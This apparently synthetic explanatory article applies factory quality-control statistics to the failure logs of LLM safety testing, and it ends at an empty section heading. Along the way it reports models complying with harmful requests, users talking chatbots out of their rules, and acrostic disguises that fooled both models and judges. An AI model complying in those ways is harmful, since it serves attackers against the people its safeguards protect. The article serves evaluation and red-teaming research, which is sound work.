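# Telling local defects from systemic alignment weaknesses by how a model's failures are distributed

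## Local defects, systemic weaknesses and the statistics of variation

Developers of large language models test them for safety before release and often afterwards. When a model fails, somebody has to decide what to repair, and one clue to the cause is how the failures are distributed over different kinds of test. Factory engineers have worked on a version of this problem since the 1920s, and most of the statistical vocabulary used here comes from them.

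Suppose two models each take 1,000 safety tests, 100 in each of ten categories, and each fails 50. The first model fails half of the self-harm tests and none of the rest, while the second fails about five in every category. Both have a 5% failure rate, but an engineer would probably start work on them in different places. The first model seems to have a gap in how it handles self-harm, perhaps because its training included too few examples on that topic. It seems less likely that the second model has ten separate gaps of about the same size, so the main suspect is something all ten categories share, such as the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

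A local defect is a weakness confined to one or a few categories, where developers can repair it. A systemic weakness lies in something that many categories depend on. A patch is a change aimed at one observed failure or failure type, such as a batch of extra training examples about self-harm. The way failures are distributed across categories could help a developer choose between a patch and a broader change. But it may mislead, since a shared weakness can affect one category much more than the others, and ten unrelated gaps can together produce an even spread of failures. This inference combines literatures that developed separately, and it still needs to be tested.

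### What evaluations and red-teaming produce

An evaluation tests a model under stated conditions, which consist of a set of prompts or tasks and a rule for deciding whether each reply passes. Red-teaming is a looser process in which people or other models look for a model's weaknesses by deliberately trying to make it behave badly, and they can change tactics as they learn what works.

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026), testers planted flaws in engineering problems and listed every miss in which the model gave no warning. They recorded the problem, the flaw and the reply for coders to classify. They left out timeouts and test software failures. When 137 calls failed on a sign-in error before any model had replied, the testers reran them. Counting those calls as failures would have mixed faults in the test setup with failures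 by the models.

A long log of failures is hard to act on case by case, so testers sort it into categories, most often by harm topic, such as weapons, fraud or self-harm. Sorting lets a team see where failures are concentrated and assign each category to someone who knows the subject. Testers who sort this way also assume that the cases in a category share a cause. That assumption can be wrong, because a topic label describes what the user asked about, while the cause may lie in how the model handles long conversations or unfamiliar languages.

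The same difficulty arises in work on AI agents. A coding agent may fail because the task is hard, because the model is weak or because that particular run went badly. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) argues for predicting which of these applies, since each calls for a different action, and proposes starting with repeated runs of the same model to tell them apart. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) borrows an engineering method that tabulates the ways a system can fail alongside their causes. It treats each cause, whether in data, tools or management, as a likely contributor to failures at more than one level of the system. If that is right, the number of causes can't be reliably inferred from a list of failures.

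### Chance causes and assignable causes

The idea that variation comes in two kinds goes back to Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Shewhart (1931) starts *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* with an exercise in which the reader tries to write the letter a several times, making each one identical. Nobody can do it, because the paper is rough, the pencil lead varies, and there are other influences that no one could list. Yet one person's a's stay within a certain range and remain recognisably that person's. Shewhart called any unknown cause a chance cause, and he called a phenomenon controlled if past experience lets us predict, within limits, how it will vary. A controlled process can still be a bad one, such as a process in which 5% of the output is defective every month.

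In most factories, though, Shewhart also found causes that were not part of any steady background, which he called assignable causes. He postulated that engineers could find and remove them, and some years of experience supported this.

His first set of figures comes close to the two models above. Over twelve months, inspectors found on average 1.09% defective items in one type of apparatus and 0.95% in another, so the averages hardly separate them. Type A had two bad months, at 3.0% and 2.8%. Both fell outside the limits Shewhart drew for chance variation, and he advised looking for a specific cause. Type B also had months at 3.0% and 2.8%, and there he advised leaving things to chance. What differs is the size of the samples. The inspectors looked at nearly 500 items of type A a month but only about 150 of type B, and among so few, three bad items in place of one is ordinary luck. The usual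 rule puts the upper limit three standard deviations above the average, at

p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the average fraction defective and n the number of items inspected. That comes to about 2.5% for type A and 3.3% for type B.

Shewhart admitted that no theorem shows such limits pick out real causes, and he defended them by their results. For about thirty kinds of telephone part, engineers investigated the months when the fraction defective fell outside the limits, and the average dropped from 1.4% in 1923–24 to 0.8% in 1926. Similar limits for a language model's failure categories would also need to be justified by their results.

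### Deming's version

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught these methods in Japan from 1950, gave the two kinds of cause the names most people now use. *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971) describes a special cause as one that affects a specific worker or machine, and a common cause as a fault of the system, such as poor light or unsuitable raw material, that affects all the workers equally. Common-cause variation is therefore what the whole process produces in its ordinary working, and special-cause variation is what an identifiable disturbance adds.

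Deming changed Shewhart's advice as well as his terms. Shewhart's scheme leaves chance variation alone once the assignable causes are gone. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) argued that this is sound advice for the worker at the machine but bad advice for management, who can change the lighting, the material or the design. In his view, removing a special cause does not improve the system, because it only returns the process to the level the system is already capable of.

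One of Deming's charts is the closest this older literature comes to comparing failure categories. It shows the fraction of defective items that each of 20 workers made in the same week, doing essentially the same job. The points scatter around 2% and none stands out. Deming concluded that the workers could do no better, and that management must either find the common causes or accept 2% permanently. If ten failure categories replace the 20 workers, the model that fails a little everywhere looks like this chart. The model that fails on self-harm looks like a shop in which one worker makes nearly all the defective items. In this reading, a local defect corresponds to a special cause and a systemic weakness to a common cause.

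People don't readily think of the second kind of explanation. The sociologist Harry Alpert, who coined the term "common cause" in 1947, gave the example of a prison riot. Officials and sociologists write a detailed report explaining why the riot happened at that prison, and overlook that most other prisons have the same conditions and could have had the riot instead. Similarly, a report on a single alarming chatbot transcript may explain at length what was peculiar about that conversation, even though the model would have failed in many others.

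### The two mistakes

In *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, Shraim (2018) credits Shewhart with identifying two errors in interpreting variation. The first is reacting to common-cause variation as if it had a special cause, and the second is treating variation from a special cause as common-cause variation.

With a language model, a team makes the first mistake when it patches ten categories one after another although the underlying problem is weak refusal training. It makes the same mistake on a smaller scale when failures on fraud go from four in 100 to eight between two test runs and it rushes out a fix. Both counts are unremarkable if the true rate is 5%. The team would make the second mistake if it left alone the model that fails half its self-harm tests because the overall failure rate of 5% is about normal. A team that rebuilt its whole training method to fix that one gap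 would also be misreading a special cause, at greater expense.

*The Logic of Evaluation* (Deming, 1975) gives an example of a change that was taken for success but could have been noise. A governor put 200 more policemen on the highways, and serious accidents fell from 74 in one month to 63 in the next. If accidents are independent, the square root of a monthly count has a variance of about ¼ whatever the underlying rate, so the difference between two months' square roots has a standard deviation of about √(¼ + ¼), or 0.71. The observed difference is √74 − √63, about 0.67, which is less than one standard deviation. The police may have helped, but the drop is too small to show that they did. A drop from 74 failures to 63 after a patch would be equally weak evidence that the patch worked.

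Acting on noise can also do harm. Quality engineers call this tampering, and Deming demonstrated it with a funnel and a marble. Shraim had three student volunteers fire a catapult, first leaving the settings alone and then adjusting them to hit a target. The distance between the control limits, which measures how widely the shots spread, grew from 11.1 inches to 28.1. It fell to 8.9 inches when the students steadied the catapult and released it the same way each time. This classroom demonstration with one team is limited evidence. Practice may explain part of the final improvement, but it is unlikely to explain why the spread grew in the second round.

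Control limits are a compromise between investigating every uptick, which wastes effort on noise, and waiting for overwhelming evidence, which means missing real defects. A compromise is needed because nobody can avoid both mistakes entirely.

In *Out of the Crisis*, in a passage that the Deming Institute reproduces, Deming wrote that in his experience about 94% of troubles and possibilities for improvement belong to the system and 6% to special causes. In 1975 he had put the split at 85 to 15, adding that he meant the percentages only to indicate that, in his experience, faults of the system outweigh special causes. Both splits are one consultant's judgement about factories and offices, so they are no evidence of what share of a language model's failures is systemic. At most, they are a reason not to look only for local causes.

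### Judging a batch and improving the process

What a test result can prove depends on its intended use. *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) divides studies into two types by what people will act on. In an enumerative study, they will act on the material they are studying. A buyer samples a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it, and does not need to know how the ore came to be that way. In an analytic study, they will act on the process that produced the material, to get better results in future. Farmers compare two varieties of wheat to improve next year's harvest, and this year's grain does not matter in itself.

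Deming distinguishes enumerative from analytic studies by asking whether examining everything would settle the question. Assaying a whole shipload answers the buyer's question, apart from errors in the assay. The formula for sampling error reflects this with the factor (1/n − 1/N), where n is the size of the sample and N the size of the whole, which falls to zero when n equals N. An analytic study has no such factor, because Deming treats even a fully inspected week of output as a sample of what the process can produce.

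The same 1,000 safety tests can serve both uses. Someone who wants to know how many of those prompts a given model fails is asking an enumerative question, and running all of them answers it, though the model may answer the same prompt differently on another day. A developer who wants to know why the model fails, and what to change, is asking about the process, meaning the training data, the refusal training and the filters around the model. Diagnosis is therefore analytic even when every test has been run, because the change has to work on prompts that nobody has written yet, and often on a successor model as well.

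In an enumerative study, statisticians can calculate the risk of error and reduce it by taking a larger sample. Deming held that nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study, because future conditions will differ from those of the test, and only knowledge of the subject, not statistical theory, can account for the difference. So a tiny p-value for "these failures are unevenly spread" does not measure the probability that a patch will work.

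Red-teamers choose their attacks by hunch, so their attempts are what Deming, in the same paper, calls a judgment sample. He thought such a sample was worth no more than the reputation of whoever signs the report for estimating how often something occurs. He was much more willing to accept one for analytic purposes, since much of science began with whatever patients or fields were at hand. By that standard, a hand-picked set of attacks is weak evidence of how often ordinary users will see a failure, but if the testers randomise properly, it can establish that two versions of a model differ substantially under those attacks.

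### Two traps in the analogy

Control charts follow one process through time. An engineer plots a result each week and, according to *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025), regards the process as in control if every point lies inside the limits and the points form no obvious pattern. Failure categories such as weapons, fraud and self-harm are compared at a single moment and have no natural order, so a run of rising points across them means nothing, though it would alarm an engineer reading a chart over time. Deming's chart of 20 workers shows that a comparison at one moment can be legitimate, but those workers were doing essentially the same job on about the same number of items. Ten categories of safety test are ten different jobs, and a category can stand out because its tests are harder.

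"Special" also changes its meaning between the two settings. Over time, special causes often come and go. A local defect in a finished model persists, so a model that fails half its self-harm tests today will fail about half of them next week. A chart of that category over time would show a stable process with no special cause. Deming met a similar case in a skilled worker who stencilled figures on to dials for the output of 100 others. Her manager was sure that every spoiled dial was avoidable. Her weekly count of defectives turned out to be in control, which for Deming meant that she could not lower it by trying harder and that the operation itself had to change. The problem was confined to one workbench, but over time it was still a common cause. Anyone applying this vocabulary to language models therefore has to specify whether a cause is special relative to the other categories or to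 last month.

The terms are also easy to confuse. Statisticians use "systematic error" as a synonym for the effect of a special cause, because it stands out from random noise. A systemic weakness, in the sense used here, is a fault of the system and so corresponds to a common cause. A reader who moves between a statistics textbook and a safety report can easily mix up "systematic" and "systemic". "Common-cause failure" can mislead too, because in reliability engineering it means that several components, such as a main pump and its backup, fail together from one fault.

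## Turning red-team results into comparable failure rates

Comparing categories requires a failure rate for each one, which is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts that could have produced them. Red-team failure logs rarely provide this rate directly. A log may omit the attempts, and even if it includes them, the testers may have tried harder on some topics than on others. Either problem can make a local defect look systemic or a systemic weakness look local.

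### Counts without attempts

Public collections of AI incidents list only failures. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 chatbot conversations that were backed by credible evidence and had mostly public text. It sorted them into ten kinds of hazard. Misinformation and fabrication accounted for more than a third. Replies that didn't follow from the conversation and users persuading a system to ignore its instructions accounted for about 10% each.

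These incident counts can't show whether making things up is the main weakness of chatbots, because nobody knows how many conversations produced them. Suppose people hold 30 million conversations in which they ask for facts, and 1 million in which they try to talk a customer-service bot out of its rules. If the first group yields 24 reported incidents and the second yields 7, misinformation accounts for more than three times as many incidents, but the rate of reported incidents is nearly nine times higher in the second group.

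Publicity distorts the picture further. An embarrassing reply spreads on social media, while a leak of someone's data may never reach a journalist. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge this bias and warn against treating their collection as a quantitative benchmark. The collection does show that certain failures happen in real use, and roughly how much harm they do. For example, a model that lost the thread of a conversation usually did the operator little harm, while manipulated systems more often did moderate or serious damage. A company's own bug reports have the same strengths and limitations.

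Replaying real traffic is one way to get a denominator. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers take real conversations, keep the history intact and have an unreleased model rewrite the next reply. Because they know how many conversations they replayed, they can turn a count of failures into a rate and check that rate against production data after release.

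Testers also have to decide what counts as one attempt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses Anthropic's published result for Claude 2, which gave a response that evaluators rated more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, but users receive individual responses, and Anthropic didn't publish enough to calculate the rate per response. The two rates can differ, since on one of the four prompts only about half of the sampled responses were bad. Human red-teamers must also choose whether to count a 40-turn conversation as one attempt or as 40. Either can work, as long as every category follows the same rule.

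### Quotas and filtered prompts

Imagine that a company asks its red team for 20 successful attacks in each of ten categories. The team delivers 200 failures, spread perfectly evenly, and the evenness reflects only the instructions. If the testers needed 40 attempts to reach the quota for fraud and 400 for weapons, the failure rates are about 50% and 5%. (Both are slightly too high, because the testers stopped on a success. Subtracting one from the failures and one from the attempts corrects this.)

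A test set can produce the same effect if it keeps only the prompts that defeat existing models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on a set of difficult production conversations, which the company introduced because its models had nearly saturated the earlier tests. OpenAI built the set around cases that its models were not yet handling well, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Although it is good for measuring progress, such a set is poor for comparing categories. If a model fails 2% of candidate prompts about weapons and 20% of those about fraud, and only the failures are kept, the two categories look equally bad because the prompts that the model passed have been discarded.

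Filtering also selects for prompts that failed by chance. If a model fails each prompt in a large set one time in ten, about 90% of the prompts that fail on one run will pass on the next. A developer who had changed the model between the two runs would probably credit the change.

The most practical remedy is to apply the same attack techniques, with the same number of attempts and turns, to every topic and record everything. Some differences in difficulty will remain, because a request for a misleading sales letter is closer to ordinary work than a request for a nerve agent. Item response models can estimate how hard each test is if there are results from enough different AI models.

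For decisions about release, it also makes sense to weight the failure rates by how often people make such requests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions. They object to calling these proportions probabilities of unsafe behaviour and recommend combining them with estimates of real-world prevalence. In their calculation, systems with similar scores can then differ about tenfold in implied risk. The weighting is less useful for diagnosis, since the reason a model fails on fraud doesn't depend on how many people ask about fraud.

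### Where one category ends and the next begins

Splitting or merging categories changes how concentrated the failures look. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used 90 prompts in 18 narrow categories of five prompts each, grouped into 12 broad ones. The table below uses Broadwater's categories with invented failures, for a model that fails 12 of the 90 prompts.

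| Narrow categories | Failures | Broad categories | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability, confidentiality, integrity | 2 of 5 in each | Security risks | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Advice in heavily regulated industries | 3 of 5 | Operational misuses | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Automated decisions, unsafe autonomous operation | 0 of 5 in each | (also operational misuses) | |
| Fraud, misrepresentation, privacy | 1 of 5 in each | Deception, manipulation, privacy | 1 of 5 in each (20%) |
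| Nine others | 0 | Seven others | 0 |

With 18 categories, regulated advice has the highest failure rate, 60%, and accounts for a quarter of all failures. When these are merged into 12, security has the highest rate, 40%, and accounts for half of all failures, while regulated advice becomes part of a category whose rate is no higher than fraud's. Merging left the security rate at 40% because the three categories combined into it had equal rates, but it lowered the rate for regulated advice because the neighbouring categories had no failures. Merging can only increase a category's share of all failures, so shares are even more sensitive to category boundaries than rates are.

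Splitting categories also makes clean results more likely by luck. If the 12 failures fell at random, a category of five prompts would have none about half the time, and a category of 15 would have none just under 10% of the time. A team could mistake these results for strengths, and the control limits for narrow categories are very wide because they contain so few prompts. Testers can at least choose the categories before they see the results, and report results for both the broad and narrow categories.

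A single label can cover different kinds of prompts. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which prompts labeled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, such as operational planning and role-played stories. Labels can also overlap. Le Jeune and colleagues classified one reply, in which Microsoft's chatbot Tay denied the Holocaust, as both misinformation and discrimination. Counting one failure in two categories makes failures in those categories seem to occur together.

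How "failure" is defined matters as much. Broadwater compared Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B under three definitions. When only harmful replies counted, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%, a ratio of about four. When Broadwater also counted replies that never explicitly refuse a harmful request, the rates became 19.5% and 1.7%, a ratio of about eleven. Adding gibberish raised GPT-OSS's rate to 7.8% and lowered the ratio to 2.5. Gibberish and weak refusals probably have different causes, so it is hard to diagnose a model from a single rate that combines them.

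### Prompts that share a seed

Testers seldom write 200 unrelated prompts. More often they write 20 seed prompts and have a program rephrase each one until it has ten variants. A model that fails on one variant will probably fail on several of the others, so the 200 results contain less information than they seem to. The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of variants per seed and r is the correlation between the results of variants from the same seed. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. Dividing 200 by 5.5 gives about 36, so the 200 prompts carry the information of about 36 independent ones. If r were 0 they would count as 200, and if r were 1, as 20.

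The design effect can change a conclusion. Say the model fails 10% of the tests in one category and 20% in another, with 200 prompts in each. If the prompts were independent, the gap would be 2.8 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. With the design effect, it is 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies this correction to red-teaming and treats it as an approximation. A fuller model lets the probability of failure vary between prompt families. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a related method, clustered standard errors, for tests that ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into many languages. An analyst can also resample by drawing 20 seeds at random, allowing repeats, and recomputing the failure rate with all their variants. Doing this thousands of times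 shows how much the rate varies.

Correlations well below 0.5 still matter. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 among responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses per prompt, 2,400 responses carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. The paper also notes that shared prompts help when comparing models, because differences in prompt difficulty cancel out. They don't cancel out when comparing failure categories such as fraud and weapons, because each prompt usually belongs to only one category.

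### Judges that miss more in some categories

Few teams have people read every reply. They use an automated judge, usually another language model, and its mistakes enter the failure rate. If p is the true failure rate, s the fraction of real failures that the judge catches and f the fraction of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags, then

observed rate = ps + (1 − p)f.

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10% for both violence and financial advice. If the judge catches 90% of the violent failures and half of the bad advice, and raises no false alarms, the observed rates are 9% and 5%, and violence looks like the weaker area. False alarms can instead make a model look systemically weak. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies in every category, a model that hardly ever fails will have an observed failure rate of about 5% in all of them.

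Errors of this size are realistic. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of human raters on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three general-purpose models were usually right when they flagged a reply, but they caught only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful ones.

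The errors also differ by topic. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found language models unreliable at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and more reliable on overt harm such as violence. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tested judges on Chinese safety questions, shows that judges are not always more reliable on overt harm. One judge, PolyGuard, disagreed with the reference labels on 32.1% of cases about unethical content and 94.6% of cases about violence and terrorism. Disguised requests were even harder for the judges. When the request took the form of an acrostic, the seven judges caught between 0.67% and 13.81% of the unsafe replies. Acrostics were also one of the two disguises that worked best on the models under test. A model helped to produce the reference labels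 and experts audited only samples of them, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the labels. But a gap that wide between categories would be enough to reverse a ranking.

Asking the same judge again adds little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), repeated ratings of one item by one model had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93. By the design effect, ten such ratings are worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. It is better to have people label a random sample of replies in each category, estimate s and f there, and solve for the true rate:

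p = (observed rate − f)/(s − f).

In the example, dividing 5% by 0.5 recovers the 10% for financial advice. The correction is only as accurate as the human labels, and it becomes unreliable when s is close to f, because the judge can then hardly distinguish failures from acceptable replies.

### Failures that recur and failures that come and go

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. A model can therefore pass a prompt on one run and fail it on the next. With one run per prompt, a 5% failure rate could mean that the model always fails the same 5% of prompts, or that it fails every prompt 5% of the time.

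Broadwater's study addressed this with Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST), a method modelled on the stress-testing of electronics. It ran the 90 prompts on four models, first three times each and then up to 100 times each, and a language model judged the responses. On the three-run test, Gemma and GPT-OSS nearly tied, scoring 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 for safety. With 100 runs at temperature zero, where a model almost always picks its most likely next word, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%, using the broadest definition of failure.

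Broadwater concludes that testing with few runs hides risk, but the number of runs can't explain the whole gap. An average over three runs is less precise than an average over 100, but it is no more likely to be too low. Applying the study's three-level scoring to the 100-run results gives Gemma about 0.88, well short of 0.978. The two tests probably scored the replies differently.

Extra runs reveal which prompts fail only sometimes. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will pass three runs in a row 86% of the time, but 50 runs in a row only 8% of the time. Broadwater found that the estimates settled after about 20 to 50 runs.

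*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) describes the method with about 225 prompts, and its figures allow a rough check on how random the failures were. Over three runs at temperature zero, 14.4% of replies failed, and 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. About 65% of pairs would have had no failures if each model had failed at random at its own average rate, compared with 85.6% if every pair that failed once had failed all three times. The actual figure is much closer to the second, so most of these failures recurred.

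This limits what a very long test can establish about a category. The 100-run test produced 9,000 replies per model, but from only 90 prompts. If repeated runs of a prompt correlate at 0.8, the design effect makes the 9,000 replies equivalent to about 112 independent ones. Each category has only five prompts, and more runs of those five can't show how the model would handle a sixth.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

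Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, measured the same distinction with a standard statistical tool. They ran each question at least 30 times and split the model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

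For a pass/fail test, let q be the fraction of runs that fail on a given prompt. The error is q, which is the sum of the squared bias, q², and the variance, q(1 − q). Hägele and colleagues used this form for the unit tests in their coding tasks. Over many prompts, the incoherence is the sum of q(1 − q) divided by the sum of q. A model that fails the same 5 of 100 prompts on every run has an incoherence of 0, and a model that fails each of the 100 prompts on 5% of runs has an incoherence of 0.95, though both have a failure rate of 5%.

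Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks, and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance rather than bias. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, where accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance without changing the bias. The researchers predicted that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

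That prediction drew most of the criticism. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argued that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. RobertM also objected that the measure ignores how much error is left. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias counts as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. The pass/fail arithmetic supports this objection, because incoherence on a single test equals 1 − q and therefore rises as failures become rarer.

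Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, apologised for the hasty accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He replied that the measure describes what errors look like when they occur, and that the effect of longer tasks is very robust. The blog post by Hägele and colleagues now describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

Other critics accepted the measurements but disputed the explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The scatter would then be a property of the questions and reveal little about the models. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, argued that measuring consistency on benchmark questions can't detect a model that drifts steadily away from reality while passing its tests, and that the hot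 mess paper therefore gives organisations no good reason to concentrate on accidents.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* raises the most useful objection for diagnosis. An agent may fail erratically because it lost track of an instruction from early in a long task, because it never looked for information it needed, or because its training left a gap in its values. Each cause needs a different repair. The post suggests repeating the safety-relevant information just before the decision to see whether the failures stop, but reports no results. If the post is right, high variance shows that failures are intermittent but doesn't identify their cause.

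None of this undermines the split as a description of a test log. The weak point is using measurements on benchmark questions to forecast future systems, and a team that wants to know what to repair doesn't need that forecast.

### Random failures and common causes

The second model in the opening example fails about five tests in each of ten categories. It might fail the same 50 prompts on every run, or it might fail each of the 1,000 prompts 5% of the time. Both patterns produce the same table of failures by category, and only repeated runs can distinguish them.

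The second is the closest counterpart of common-cause variation. No feature of a prompt explains why it failed on this run and passed on the last, just as nothing in particular explains why one of Shewhart's handwritten a's came out wider than the next. But the failure rate is predictable, and it comes from the ordinary working of the whole model. Training largely determines how likely a failure is, and the random choice of words then decides which runs fail. Lowering the temperature may not help much. In Broadwater's calibration runs, Gemma failed 5.5% of the time at temperature 0, compared with 7.6% at temperature 1.

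Random failures suggest a systemic weakness only if they are spread over every category. A model that fails 5% of the time on self-harm and never on anything else has a local defect, even though its failures are intermittent. Prompts that fail on every run may share a cause that reaches across topics, such as being written in verse. These recurring failures are easier to investigate, because an engineer can compare a prompt that always fails with a similar one that always passes.

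Random failures also make repairs hard to check. If a model fails on a prompt 5% of the time and a developer patches it after one bad transcript, a single rerun will pass 95% of the time even if the patch did nothing. The developer needs 59 clean runs in a row before the chance that an ineffective patch would pass them all falls below 5%.

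## Testing whether failures are evenly spread across categories

Even if a model's true failure rate is the same in every category, luck will make some categories look worse than others. Statistical tests estimate how much of this unevenness luck can explain. We can illustrate them with three invented models, each tested on 200 prompts in each of ten categories. The prompts are independent, so no two share a seed.

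| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures by category | 9, 14, 11, 13, 10, 15, 12, 11, 14, 11 | 66 in one, 6 in each of the others | 66 in one, 12 in each of the others |
| All failures | 120 (6%) | 120 (6%) | 174 (8.7%) |
| Control limits | 1.0% to 11.0% | 1.0% to 11.0% | 2.7% to 14.7% |
| Categories outside the limits | none | one | one |
| Chi-square (9 degrees of freedom) | 3.0 | 287 | 165 |

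Real models with the same average may differ much less than A and B. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored eleven models for social harm on 901 prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly equal average scores, 0.46 and 0.45. On the worst 5% of prompts they averaged 3.50 and 3.78, a difference of about 8%.

### Control limits across categories

Shewhart's control limits apply directly, with p̄ as the failure rate over all categories and n as the number of prompts in each. The limits are three standard errors above and below p̄. With a mean of 6% and 200 prompts per category, one standard error is 1.68 percentage points, so the limits run from about 1% to 11%, or from 2 failures to 22. Model A's failure rates range from 4.5% to 7.5% across categories, all within the limits. Model B's bad category fails 33% of the time, which is 16 standard errors above the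 mean.

Health statisticians already use such limits to compare hospitals. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, call the simplest version the common-mean model, because it assumes that every hospital has the same true death rate and that all differences are due to chance. The limits are narrower for larger hospitals, so they form a funnel on a chart that arranges hospitals by size. *The impact of the introduction of liquid based cytology on the variation* used this layout, which also suits failure categories, to chart the share of inadequate cervical samples at 45 medical practices.

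Categories of safety test differ in difficulty, much as hospitals differ in how ill their patients are. Pavlou and colleagues adjust for this by dividing a hospital's deaths by the number that a risk model predicts for its patients. A tester could do something similar with results from other language models. If comparable models fail 3% of the weapons prompts and 9% of the fraud prompts, the expected number of failures in 200 prompts is 6 for weapons and 18 for fraud. A model that fails 12 times in each category has equal raw rates, but it has twice the expected failures on weapons and two-thirds of the expected failures on fraud. This adjustment hides any weakness that the comparison models share.

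### One test for the whole table

A control chart judges each category separately. The chi-square test combines them by adding up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts:

χ² = Σ(kᵢ − np̄)² / (np̄(1 − p̄)),

where kᵢ is the number of failures in category i. If all ten true rates are equal, χ² averages 9, the number of categories minus one, and exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. Model A's expected count is 12 per category and its squared gaps add up to 34, so χ² is 34/11.28, or about 3.0. Model B's squared gaps add up to 3,240, which gives about 287.

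Model A's failures are spread slightly more evenly than we would usually expect by chance. If failures were equally likely in all ten categories, the value would be 3.0 or less about one time in 28. That isn't alarming, but a value close to zero would be a reason to ask whether the testers had worked to a quota.

The chart and the test can give different results. Suppose five categories have 18 failures each and the other five have 6 each. Every rate is inside the control limits, yet χ² is 32, and chance alone would produce a value that large less than one time in 1,000. The chart is better at finding one large defect, while the test is better at detecting many moderate differences but doesn't identify which categories are responsible.

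Real models' failures are often spread very unevenly across categories. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) tested variants of the model Mistral-Large on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. The variant labelled "Helpful" complied with 4% of the harassment requests and 72% of the misinformation requests, and testing for equal rates across all six categories gives a χ² of about 70 on 5 degrees of freedom. But no two topics are equally hard for a model, so with enough prompts the test would reject equal rates for almost any model, which is why the size of the differences matters more than the p-value.

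*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) also found significant differences between harm categories, in tests of older models such as GPT-4. It used a Friedman test, which ranks the categories within each set of results and checks whether the same ones keep ranking worst. A category that ranks worst for several models may contain harder prompts, so this result is weaker evidence of a local defect than an outlier in one model would be.

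### A spike and a raised floor

On a control chart, model C looks like model B, with one category far above the limits and nine within them. But in those nine categories, B fails 3% of the time and C fails 6%. Chi-square doesn't reveal this difference because it measures unevenness. It is lower for C than for B, even though C has the same spike and more failures, because the spike stands out less against C's higher failure rate elsewhere.

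An analyst can find the floor by excluding the spike and recalculating the failure rate. B's other categories have 54 failures in 1,800 prompts (3%), and C's have 108 (6%). If a patch brings C's bad category down to 12 failures, it removes 31% of the model's failures and leaves 120 spread evenly over ten categories, which is in effect model A. Bringing B's bad category down to 6 would remove half of that model's failures. Whether a 6% floor is too high can't be judged from the chart alone, and requires an outside standard such as an earlier version of the model.

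Recalculating without the spike can also uncover a smaller defect. Suppose one of B's ordinary categories had 18 failures (9%) instead of 6. The spike raises the average, which raises the upper limit to 11.9%, so 9% doesn't stand out. Without the spike, the upper limit falls to about 7.7%, and 9% is above it.

### How many prompts the tests need

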